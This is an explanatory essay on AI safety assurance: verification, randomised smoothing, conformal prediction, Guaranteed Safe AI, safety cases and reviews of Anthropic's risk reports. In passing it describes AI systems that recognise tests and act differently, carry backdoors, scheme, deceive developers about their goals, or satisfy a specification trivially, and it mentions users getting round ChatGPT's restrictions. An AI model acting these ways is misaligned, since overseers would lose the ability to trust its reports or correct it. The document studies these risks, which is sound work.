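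Some later verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this isn't enough, because the deployed network is a different mathematical object from the one the verifier analyses. They built networks that behave well in theory but misbehave in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them. An attacker must tamper with the network and know a good deal about the environment it will run in, so the attack mainly concerns buyers who don't trust their supplier. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution.

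Rounding also caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. A counterexample now refutes a rival's proof only if it meets the specification exactly in that environment. If the network's output misses by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the rival's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and accept that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

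### Guarantees with exceptions

Because exact verification is so hard for large networks, some researchers accept a theorem with a stated chance of error. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to an image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p, which must be above one half, then no change to the image smaller than the following radius can alter the result:

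radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This simplified formula for the radius treats all the other labels as one. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The radius of 0.64 is a distance calculated over all the pixel values together, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel of a colour photograph from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is already outside the radius, and a sticker on a stop sign is a far larger change. The radius does cover a change to every pixel of a 224 by 224 image, but only if the change is smaller than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

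The true value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it from the noisy copies. If 100 copies all get the same label and the tester allows a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the lower bound on p is 0.933 and the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.75. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises to 1.60. Someone who certifies 10,000 images at this error rate could expect up to ten false certificates. The certificate applies only to the whole noisy procedure, so it doesn't cover a car that runs the classifier once per image to save time.

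Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose a hospital wants the list to include the true diagnosis 90 per cent of the time. Its staff take 99 past patients and score each one by how badly the true diagnosis fitted the model's output. For a new patient, the program lists every diagnosis that scores no higher than the 90th smallest of those 99 scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being in the lowest 90.

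This argument works for any model, however poor, because a poor model produces longer lists. A list of every known disease would always include the right one. The 90 per cent is also an average over patients. If four fifths of them are adults, for whom the list includes the right disease 95 per cent of the time, and the rest are children, for whom it does so 70 per cent of the time, the average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90. The theorem still holds, but the list would miss the right disease three times as often as a paediatrician relying on "90 per cent coverage" would expect. The hospital could calibrate separately for children if it had enough records, but the same problem could then occur in some smaller group of children. If next year's patients differ from the 99, the theorem no longer applies.

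In safe reinforcement learning, where an agent should keep its cost below a limit, theorems of very different strength are called guarantees. A bound in expectation limits only the average cost, as the limit of 25 in Safety Gym does, so it allows an occasional disastrous episode. A bound with high probability might state that at least 95 per cent of episodes stay at or below 25. This limits how often episodes exceed 25, but not by how much. In some papers the 95 per cent refers to training runs instead, meaning that training produces an acceptable policy 19 times out of 20, and a reader has to check the theorem to see which is meant.

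Other theorems apply only at convergence. Suppose a proof shows that, over the first K episodes, a method exceeds the limit on unsafe steps by at most 100√K in total. The average excess per episode is then at most 100/√K, which shrinks towards zero, so the paper can correctly state that the method converges to a safe policy. After 10,000 episodes, the average excess could still be 1 and the total 10,000. This doesn't matter in a simulator, but a robot learning among people might have taken those 10,000 extra unsafe steps around them. Proofs of this kind also often assume a small, finite number of situations, while the experiments in the same paper use a neural network on a problem with infinitely many.

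### "Guaranteed Safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. In a footnote, the paper explains that it uses "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider do, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The specification should include society's criteria for risk, ideally decided through collective deliberation. This makes the proposal closer to ISO/IEC Guide 51 than most machine learning papers are.

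Dalrymple and colleagues argue for guarantees because testing can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its restrictions within a day. A model could also contain a backdoor that no tester would find, or detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They conclude that the most capable systems need the kind of quantitative evidence that regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers would mostly accept that testing is not enough, since they don't rely on it alone for software either. But regulators approve aircraft on arguments that combine proof with other evidence, so the limits of testing don't show that proof has to be the main evidence.

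The proposal also works only if someone can write the specification. The paper's examples range from translating computer code, where the new program must do the same as the old one, to household robots that must never harm people. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. A measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for it. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so even a perfect test for fakes wouldn't define misinformation.

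Nora Ammann, one of the 17, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a specification need not capture everything people value if it marks out a region in which the system is certainly all right. It can be enough to show that a simple backup controller could recover the system from any state the AI puts it in over the next few steps. She also concedes that the approach suits chatbots poorly, because language is too open a domain, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that people understand well. This restriction is sensible, but it excludes the AI systems that most people use.

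World models have drawn the most criticism. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only shifts the problem, since someone must now show that the model matches reality. Dickson gives the example of a machine that makes DNA and must provably never make a harmful virus. He argues that scientists would have to simulate an entire body for years to predict exactly what a new virus does to a person. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in a single, very simple cell.

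Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it is never wrong. If a model only places a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees, anything proved from it holds if the temperature does stay below 50. For the virus, she would check every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and block any that might help the virus enter a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which she accepts. Her reply refutes the argument that a guarantee requires simulating a body. It doesn't establish that the DNA is harmless, because someone could instead insert a sequence directly into a cell, as Dickson mentions. Each such route needs its own specification, which nobody can write for an unknown route.

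Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001, this is 95 per cent over 50 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods, and the formula shows why. Ammann proposes verifying a short stretch at a time, monitoring the system while it runs, and handing control to the backup if reality departs from the model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks the model. But the commenter has a point about the word "guarantee", because few people who hear "guaranteed safe"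 will expect that the guarantee may lapse in the next minute.

The dispute is partly about how strong a guarantee has to be. Dickson understands the proposal to promise failure rates of zero. Ammann replies that it also allows a proven upper limit on the chance of failure, or an estimate that would become correct if the computer ran for long enough. Dalrymple and colleagues do include guarantees that hold only in the limit in their definition, but they rate verifiers of this kind below the level they consider strong. Ammann herself writes that one can't trust any particular estimate of this kind, so a system could qualify as "Guaranteed Safe" based on an estimate that nobody should rely on yet.

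### The British programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into these ideas, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, set up the programme. It originally aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

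ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. Shortly before applications closed, it cancelled a competition for a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems as well. Ammann, who has taken over as director, writes in a new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for proof and on cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects.

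The new projects use AI to prove properties of ordinary software and hardware, such as code on Android phones, and most of them don't try to guarantee the behaviour of an AI system. The critics had fewer objections to this. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified software written by AI, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. Because ARIA gave up the larger demonstration before anyone had tried it, the change of plan doesn't refute the 2024 proposal, but the proposal still lacks a working example that includes a highly capable AI.

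### Cheaper proofs

By 2026, AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs of a kind that had taken specialists years. A small program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI or even understand the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of such a checker at a few hundred lines of code.

This is a large gain for ordinary software. In an American military research programme, testers attacked systems, including a crewed helicopter, that were built on verified components, and Ammann reports that the components withstood the attacks. Few organisations could do such work, because the effort of proof grew so quickly with program size. If AI does the proving, a company can verify more of its code and repeat the proof after every change, whereas a tester counting failure-free hours has to restart the count.

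Proofs that are easy to produce help less with a trained network, because the main difficulty there is knowing what to prove. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a program that extracts the method a small network has learned for adding numbers and rewrites it as ordinary code. His group then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. Everyone agrees on what addition is, but there is no comparable definition of a pedestrian, so the same technique could not prove that a network detects pedestrians correctly.

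A faster prover does not fix a faulty specification. An AI asked for a program that returns a list of names in alphabetical order could write one that always returns an empty list. This meets the specification, because an empty list is never out of order. Requiring the result to contain the same names as the original would fix the problem, but a person has to notice the omission first. AI can help by finding surprising cases that a specification allows, as Ammann suggests, but somebody still has to decide whether each case is acceptable.

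Ammann recognises this in her plan for the British programme. As proving gets easier, she writes, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care. The programme is funding tools for that work, and research on how the people affected could deliberate about acceptable levels of risk. She also lists a more practical difficulty, which Dickson had raised too. A regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer needs some way to tell that it is about the machine the manufacturer actually sells.

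## What assurance means, and what a safety case must show

Engineers use "assurance" to mean justified confidence that a claim about a system holds, and also the work that produces this confidence. That work can include a formal proof, tests, inspections and a written argument.

An assessor needs reasons that other people can check, so confidence alone isn't enough. An operator who has used the machine with the blade for ten years may trust its brake completely, and may be right, without having a reason that would convince a stranger.

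Designers have to record some of those reasons as they work. If they don't write down why the switch trips once the cover has lifted 5 mm, an assessor can't recover the reason later by measuring the switch. The assessor should be independent of the designers, who may well overlook the same thing twice. IEC 61508 calls for more independence at higher integrity levels: a different person may be enough to assess a SIL 1 function, but a SIL 4 function needs a separate organisation. Engineers also expect developers to write down what could prove their claim wrong, so that the assessor knows where to look.

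The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities for AI safety, defines assurance differently, as "the broader process of determining if a system performs as intended" (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). A system may perform exactly as its designer intended and still be unsafe, like a blade with no cover. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by including validation in assurance, which means checking whether the system meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society". But their definition doesn't cover how confident anyone should be, or whether the remaining risk is tolerable. They note that other authors define these terms differently and that their glossary only records their own usage.

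An example in the Consensus shows why justification matters. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated a model that the Consensus calls Claude 4.6. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo concluded that the results could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Even if such a model performed as intended in every trial, a tester might have little reason to expect the same behaviour in use.

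### The parts of a safety case

Engineers often use a safety case to justify their claim that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes its definition from a 2007 British Ministry of Defence standard, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The argument should be compelling, comprehensible and valid.

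For the machine with the blade, the team would begin with the context and the hazardous events, such as a hand reaching the blade while it spins. The team can then replace a vague claim like "the machine is safe" with one specific enough that it could be wrong, such as "the risk to a trained operator who cleans the blade once a day is tolerable."

In the argument, the team breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why together they establish it. The evidence is the records that support the smaller claims. The team also states its assumptions and remaining doubts. It keeps the case up to date until the machine goes out of service, because a new supplier, a new use or an accident elsewhere can undermine a claim that was sound at first.

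Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which Timothy Kelly described in a 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of York. By 2014, three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, according to Feakins and colleagues. The notation gives each kind of element its own shape. Here is a small case for the blade, with invented test results:

| Label | Element and shape | Content | Attached to |
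|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal (rectangle) | The risk to operators who clean the machine is tolerable | – |
| C1 | Context (rounded rectangle) | A factory; trained adults; one cleaning a day | G1 |
| C2 | Context | Hazard analysis with two events: a hand reaches the moving blade, or the motor restarts during cleaning | S1 |
| S1 | Strategy (parallelogram) | Deal with each event in the hazard analysis separately | G1 |
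| G2 | Goal | The blade stops before a hand can reach it | S1 |
| G3 | Goal, undeveloped (rectangle with a diamond) | The motor cannot restart while the cover is open | S1 |
| A1 | Assumption (oval) | Nobody tapes down the switch | G2 |
| Sn1 | Solution (circle) | 500 timed stops; the slowest took 0.8 seconds | G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Trial with 40 operators; the fastest took 1.6 seconds to lift the cover and touch a dummy blade | G2 |
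| Sn3 | Solution | Calculated rate of dangerous hardware failures: 4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour | G2 |
| Sn4 | Solution | Outside assessor's review of the control program | G2 |

A "solution" in GSN is a reference to data or results, not a claim. The 500 timed stops show only that the brake is quick. They support G2 because the operators in the other trial were slower than the brake. A reader who disagrees can challenge that inference, perhaps by asking whether any of the 40 operators was in a hurry.

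The table also shows where the case is unfinished. The diamond on G3 means that nobody has yet argued that the motor can't restart, so the team can't claim G1. A1 is also doubtful, because operators do tape down switches that annoy them.

Suppose the manufacturer later fits a lighter cover, and an operator can now reach the blade in 0.7 seconds. The brake works as well as before and the measured stopping times are still correct, but G2 is now false. A team that filed the safety case away after the first sale would have no reason to recheck it.

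### Nuclear plants, aircraft and "paper safety"

Britain formally introduced the safety case in nuclear regulation in 1965. Safety cases suit regulation in which the authorities set a goal and the operator has to argue that a particular plant meets it, whereas a fixed rule has to suit every plant. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations under regulations of 1992, and engineers and managers have since written them for cars, hospitals and tall buildings.

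The company that writes a safety case usually also wants permission to operate, so it can easily end up collecting reasons for a decision it has already made. Critics call the result "paper safety". In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because the type had flown for decades.

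Safety engineers had been making similar complaints. Kelly, whose notation many of these documents use, criticised safety-case "shelf-ware" in 2008. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", hoping that a different name would encourage a different attitude. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

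In 2024, researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Joshua Clymer and three colleagues defined a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. They sorted the possible arguments a developer could make into four kinds: that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Marie Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, used the Ministry of Defence's definition and asked what companies and governments would need to put safety cases into practice.

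Both papers recommended the method partly because established industries already used it. Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year, and its staff helped write templates. One of these sets out an "inability argument" that a model is not good enough at hacking to add to the danger of cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their frameworks for managing severe risks.

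Anthropic has since published documents that resemble safety cases, though it calls them risk reports. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own policy. They concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's models would autonomously take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

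The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Four smaller claims support Claim 3. One of them appeals to experience with earlier Anthropic models, and an engineer familiar with the Nimrod case would ask how the new models differ from the old ones. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for example if its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

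The report also includes a review by Claude. A model may notice errors that people miss, but engineers would be unlikely to consider Claude an independent assessor of a document about the risks from Claude models.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues reviewed 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI and found that they use the method's name and rely on its reputation but leave out much of its content. The researchers argue that Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues recommend safety cases because the method has worked in industries where failures kill people. They conclude that this record gives no reason to trust AI developers' safety cases if the developers don't adopt the techniques used in those industries.

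One of the missing techniques is systematic hazard identification. Safety engineers list a system's hazards before judging how severe each one is, whereas writers on frontier AI tend to start with catastrophe and work backwards to the capabilities that could cause it. Clymer and colleagues set the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask how this applies to a model that has learned the wrong goal. It seems odd to call the wrong goal a hazard only once the expected damage reaches a billion dollars, and someone has to decide where to set the threshold. A model that always agrees with its users might harm many of them psychologically without coming near it.

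If a safety case covers only the worst outcomes, its readers need to know that it leaves out smaller harms. A developer could argue that a separate case for the worst outcomes is reasonable, since engineers also analyse some dangers separately. ISO 26262, for example, covers only malfunctions.

Feakins and colleagues also object that most of these arguments concern only the decision to release a finished model. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout development, not because aircraft didn't crash in testing. Testing an engine by firing birds at it is one step among many. For a language model, the earlier choices include which texts to leave out of the training data. A developer can reduce a hazard at its source by removing papers on dangerous viruses before training, instead of only looking for what the finished model has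 already learned.

Their third complaint is that, in the template for the inability argument, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. GSN does allow evidence to support a goal directly, as in the table above, and the lowest goals in Feakins and colleagues' own example are supported this way. Direct evidence is enough for a claim like "The slowest of 500 stops took 0.8 seconds", which only reports a test result, but a model's failure on a set of hacking exercises doesn't establish that it poses "no risk of novel cyberattacks". A reader would at least need to know why the exercises resemble real attacks, whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and what an attacker with better tools could do.

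Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events come below it: the model deceives its developers about its goals, or it helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they list measures during development, at release and afterwards.

For weapons, they reason roughly as follows. The model knows dangerous facts because they occur in its training data, which are too extensive to clean completely. The developer therefore uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests. Since this method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on ratings may make the model more inclined to flatter users, and whoever is responsible for the risk has to decide whether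 to accept this.

The sketch is clearer than many of the arguments Feakins and colleagues criticise, because every remaining risk has an owner. But it doesn't include a tolerable level of risk, and they acknowledge that frontier AI has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements.

Their treatment of extinction is less convincing. They point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so that even a negligible chance of one would be an infinite risk. They think the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" makes this problem easier. Under that rule, a company may stop when further measures would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Suppose that an accident would do $10 billion of damage and that a new safeguard would lower its probability by one in a million. The improvement is worth

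10⁻⁶ × $10 billion = $10,000

so a company could reasonably decline to spend $5 million on the safeguard. If the damage is infinite, so is the value of any improvement, however slight, and no cost is ever disproportionate. The rule can help only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe, or has agreed to ignore probabilities below some limit.

### Replies and deeper doubts

Developers of frontier AI have some excuse for departing from engineering practice. An engineer can analyse a brake from its drawings, but nobody can predict a model's abilities from its training plan, so developers can find some hazards only by testing the finished model. Feakins and colleagues accept that the field is new and that many quantitative engineering methods may not transfer to it.

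Researchers have also begun to adapt. Buhl and colleagues discussed upkeep briefly in their 2024 paper. In 2025, Benjamin Hilton and others at the AI Security Institute described steps during development and the risk assessment that should come before a safety case. Feakins and colleagues welcome this work but find it thin. They particularly dislike a suggestion that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems, because they think the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it.

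Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that companies should write safety cases. In a 2025 essay, he warned that writing them can make people reason worse, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to believe it. He would rather have companies gather and publish evidence about the risk, whether or not it suggests the system is safe.

Feakins and colleagues answer that this is the old complaint about paper safety, and that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. They are right about what a safety case is supposed to do, but the Nimrod's safety case failed in an industry with long experience of the method, and AI companies have little experience and strong commercial reasons to release their models. The two positions may be close in practice, because a risk report still needs an argument to get from the evidence to an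 estimate, and an honestly prepared safety case can end in a decision not to release.

More fundamentally, outsiders may have little to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of evaluating safety cases puts "the cart before the horse". Companies don't normally make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark. Anthropic's eight claims are structured, but several use the words "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", and it is hard to say what observation would prove those claims wrong.

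### Assurance 2.0

In 2021, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing such arguments. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as "indefeasible confidence", which roughly means confidence that no realistic new information would overturn.

People building an Assurance 2.0 case set out the positive reasons for believing its claim. They also search for defeaters, which are reasons that would undermine the claim if they were true, and answer each one or change the design. They then assess the doubts that remain. The case for the blade merely assumes (A1) that nobody tapes down the switch. Under Assurance 2.0, "an operator tapes down the switch" would be a defeater. The manufacturer might answer it by moving the switch inside the hinge, where tape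 can't reach. An operator with a screwdriver could still remove the cover, and someone would have to decide whether to accept that risk.

This partly addresses Greenblatt's worry, because the authors must argue against their own case. But they still choose which defeaters to look for, and a company in a hurry could list only the easy ones.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI model to write some of their code. They examined the danger of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. They started from Google DeepMind's published argument about scheming, but treated it as a safety case for one component. RobotCorp's case also has to cover the people who review the code, the robots that run it and the workers nearby.

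The larger system raises questions that tests of the model alone would miss. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, if RobotCorp found that the model was scheming, it could stop using the model within minutes, but code already in its products would still be running in customers' factories. They say that companies like RobotCorp would benefit from being able to build on a safety case for the model, but that frontier developers do not currently make such cases available.

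Barrett and colleagues also worry about a modern form of paper safety. In the past, a good safety case showed that the people who wrote it understood the system. An AI can now produce a coherent document that nobody in the company understands, and managers under time pressure may approve it. Barrett and colleagues propose that whoever makes the decision should write down what they do and don't understand. That person should also be able to explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. For instance, a manager might have to predict what would happen if the volume of the model's code doubled while the number of reviewers stayed the same.

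They were able to apply the method, and it led them to change the design, but they played the roles themselves. They also devised tests of a manager's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so whether the tests would detect a manager who has only memorised the answers is not yet known.

### A conclusion without its grounds

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from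 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

An engineer might similarly agree that a machine with a blunt blade is unlikely to cut off anyone's finger, while finding no good evidence that its interlock works. The engineer would stop agreeing once the manufacturer fitted a sharper blade. AI companies replace their models every few months, usually with more capable ones, so it matters which part of the argument supports the conclusion. A regulator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know which part that was.

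METR had reached similarly mixed verdicts before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal some kinds of misaligned reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

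Anthropic does revise its risk estimates, as maintaining a safety case requires. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also made an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks less favourable, after disclosing that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. During those months, an argument that relied on that classifier would have looked as sound on paper as if the gap did not exist.

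The reviewers' independence was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions, but engineers don't usually call an assessor independent if it needs the manufacturer's permission to publish.

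They expected different terms in future, and METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the argument has gaps, but they have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see.

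## What alignment means, and whether it is a kind of safety

Anthropic and METR were assessing the danger from "misaligned" models, but researchers have no agreed definition of alignment. They generally use the word for making an AI system match what people want. They disagree about which people count, and about whether alignment concerns the system's goals, its behaviour or its effects on the world. Only some of these definitions require an aligned system to be safe, so under the others it could still injure someone.

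### Wants, intentions and values

The concern predates the term "alignment". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better check that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference, call for highly autonomous AI systems whose goals and behaviours align with human values. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues asked instead how to create agents that behave as the user intends. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) points out that these formulations look alike but differ significantly.

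Gabriel distinguishes several things an AI system can be aligned with: instructions, intentions, interests, values, the preferences that people's choices reveal, and the preferences people would have with better information. Suppose someone tells a shopping assistant to order the cheapest ladder. An assistant aligned with the instruction might order a toy ladder. One aligned with the buyer's intention orders the cheapest ladder that reaches the gutter. One aligned with the buyer's interests may reject that ladder because it wobbles. Of these three assistants, only the last pays much attention to the buyer's safety.

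Gabriel also distinguishes two degrees of ambition in alignment. Minimalists want to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes. Maximalists want it to follow the best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. Gabriel notes that a system could be safe and reliable but still far from what is best. So for a maximalist, safety is at most part of alignment.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a narrower definition, "intent alignment". He said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its users want it to do. His stereotypical bad case is an AI that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. The definition concerns the system's motive, not the result, so an assistant that orders a ladder with a cracked rung because it has no information about the crack is still aligned.

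Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling give a much fuller account in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society) at another's expense. It might keep users hooked for the developer's profit, help a user dominate other people, or restrict users too much for a collective goal such as national security. Gabriel and Keeling add cases in which nobody gains, such as a product that breaks and hurts its user, which makes many ordinary accidents a form of misalignment. They think most researchers would agree that an aligned system has to avoid all these failures, though avoiding them may not be enough.

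Gabriel (2025) argues in *A Matter of Principle?* that neither human intentions nor the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives an AI system adequate guidance when several parties are involved. If a landlord's AI assistant negotiates with a tenant, for example, it can't simply be helpful to both.

In everyday use, AI researchers give "alignment" a simpler meaning: getting models to do what people want. The blog post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by a researcher on existential risk, traces this use to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, so to get the French for "apple", a user could type a list of fruits with their French names and leave the last name blank. Further training turned the model into a product that followed instructions, and AI researchers began to use "alignment" in this sense. The blogger had used it for getting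 models to *want* to do what people want. This is different because a model can fail to do what people want simply by not knowing how.

According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals, values and behaviours, but scientists largely don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced models have. In practice, it says, alignment research therefore works on behaviour, and much of AI safety research takes alignment to mean "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

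### "Safety alignment"

Many papers on language models use the phrase "safety alignment" for training a model to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. If the request is for a bomb recipe, the preferred answer is a refusal. Researchers then measure refusal rates, often while trying to trick the model into answering. The retraining in *SafeSteer* is an example of safety alignment.

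The phrase doesn't specify whose wishes the model now matches. Refusing to give a user a bomb recipe goes against the user's intention but matches the developer's policy and, one hopes, everyone else's interests. Gabriel and Keeling's account can describe this conflict, whereas a definition that mentions only "the user's intentions" would count the refusal as misalignment.

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed how language researchers specify the social side of alignment. They searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of papers on language processing, for the years 2022 to 2025. Of 37,260 abstracts, 1,089 contained at least two of their keywords, such as "alignment", "value" and "preferences". They removed groups of papers on other subjects, such as medical text, which left 790. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts,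 and 281 papers about socially desirable behaviour in text systems remained. The papers fall into seven groups:

| How the papers treat alignment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning from people's preferences, which may conflict | 75 |
| Compatibility with values, morals or cultural norms | 66 |
| Measuring and reducing bias | 45 |
| Safety constraints | 32 |
| Fitting answers to a particular user | 25 |
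| Carrying alignment over to other languages | 21 |
| Factual and consistent dialogue | 17 |

The 32 papers on safety constraints treat alignment as a property of a system that keeps refusing, or answers safely, even when users try to get around its constraints. According to Dönmez and Falenska, the standards for what counts as harmful often come from existing datasets, and researchers don't systematically check whether those standards are valid or suit the people who will use the system. An engineer would want to know which hazard each refusal was meant to address.

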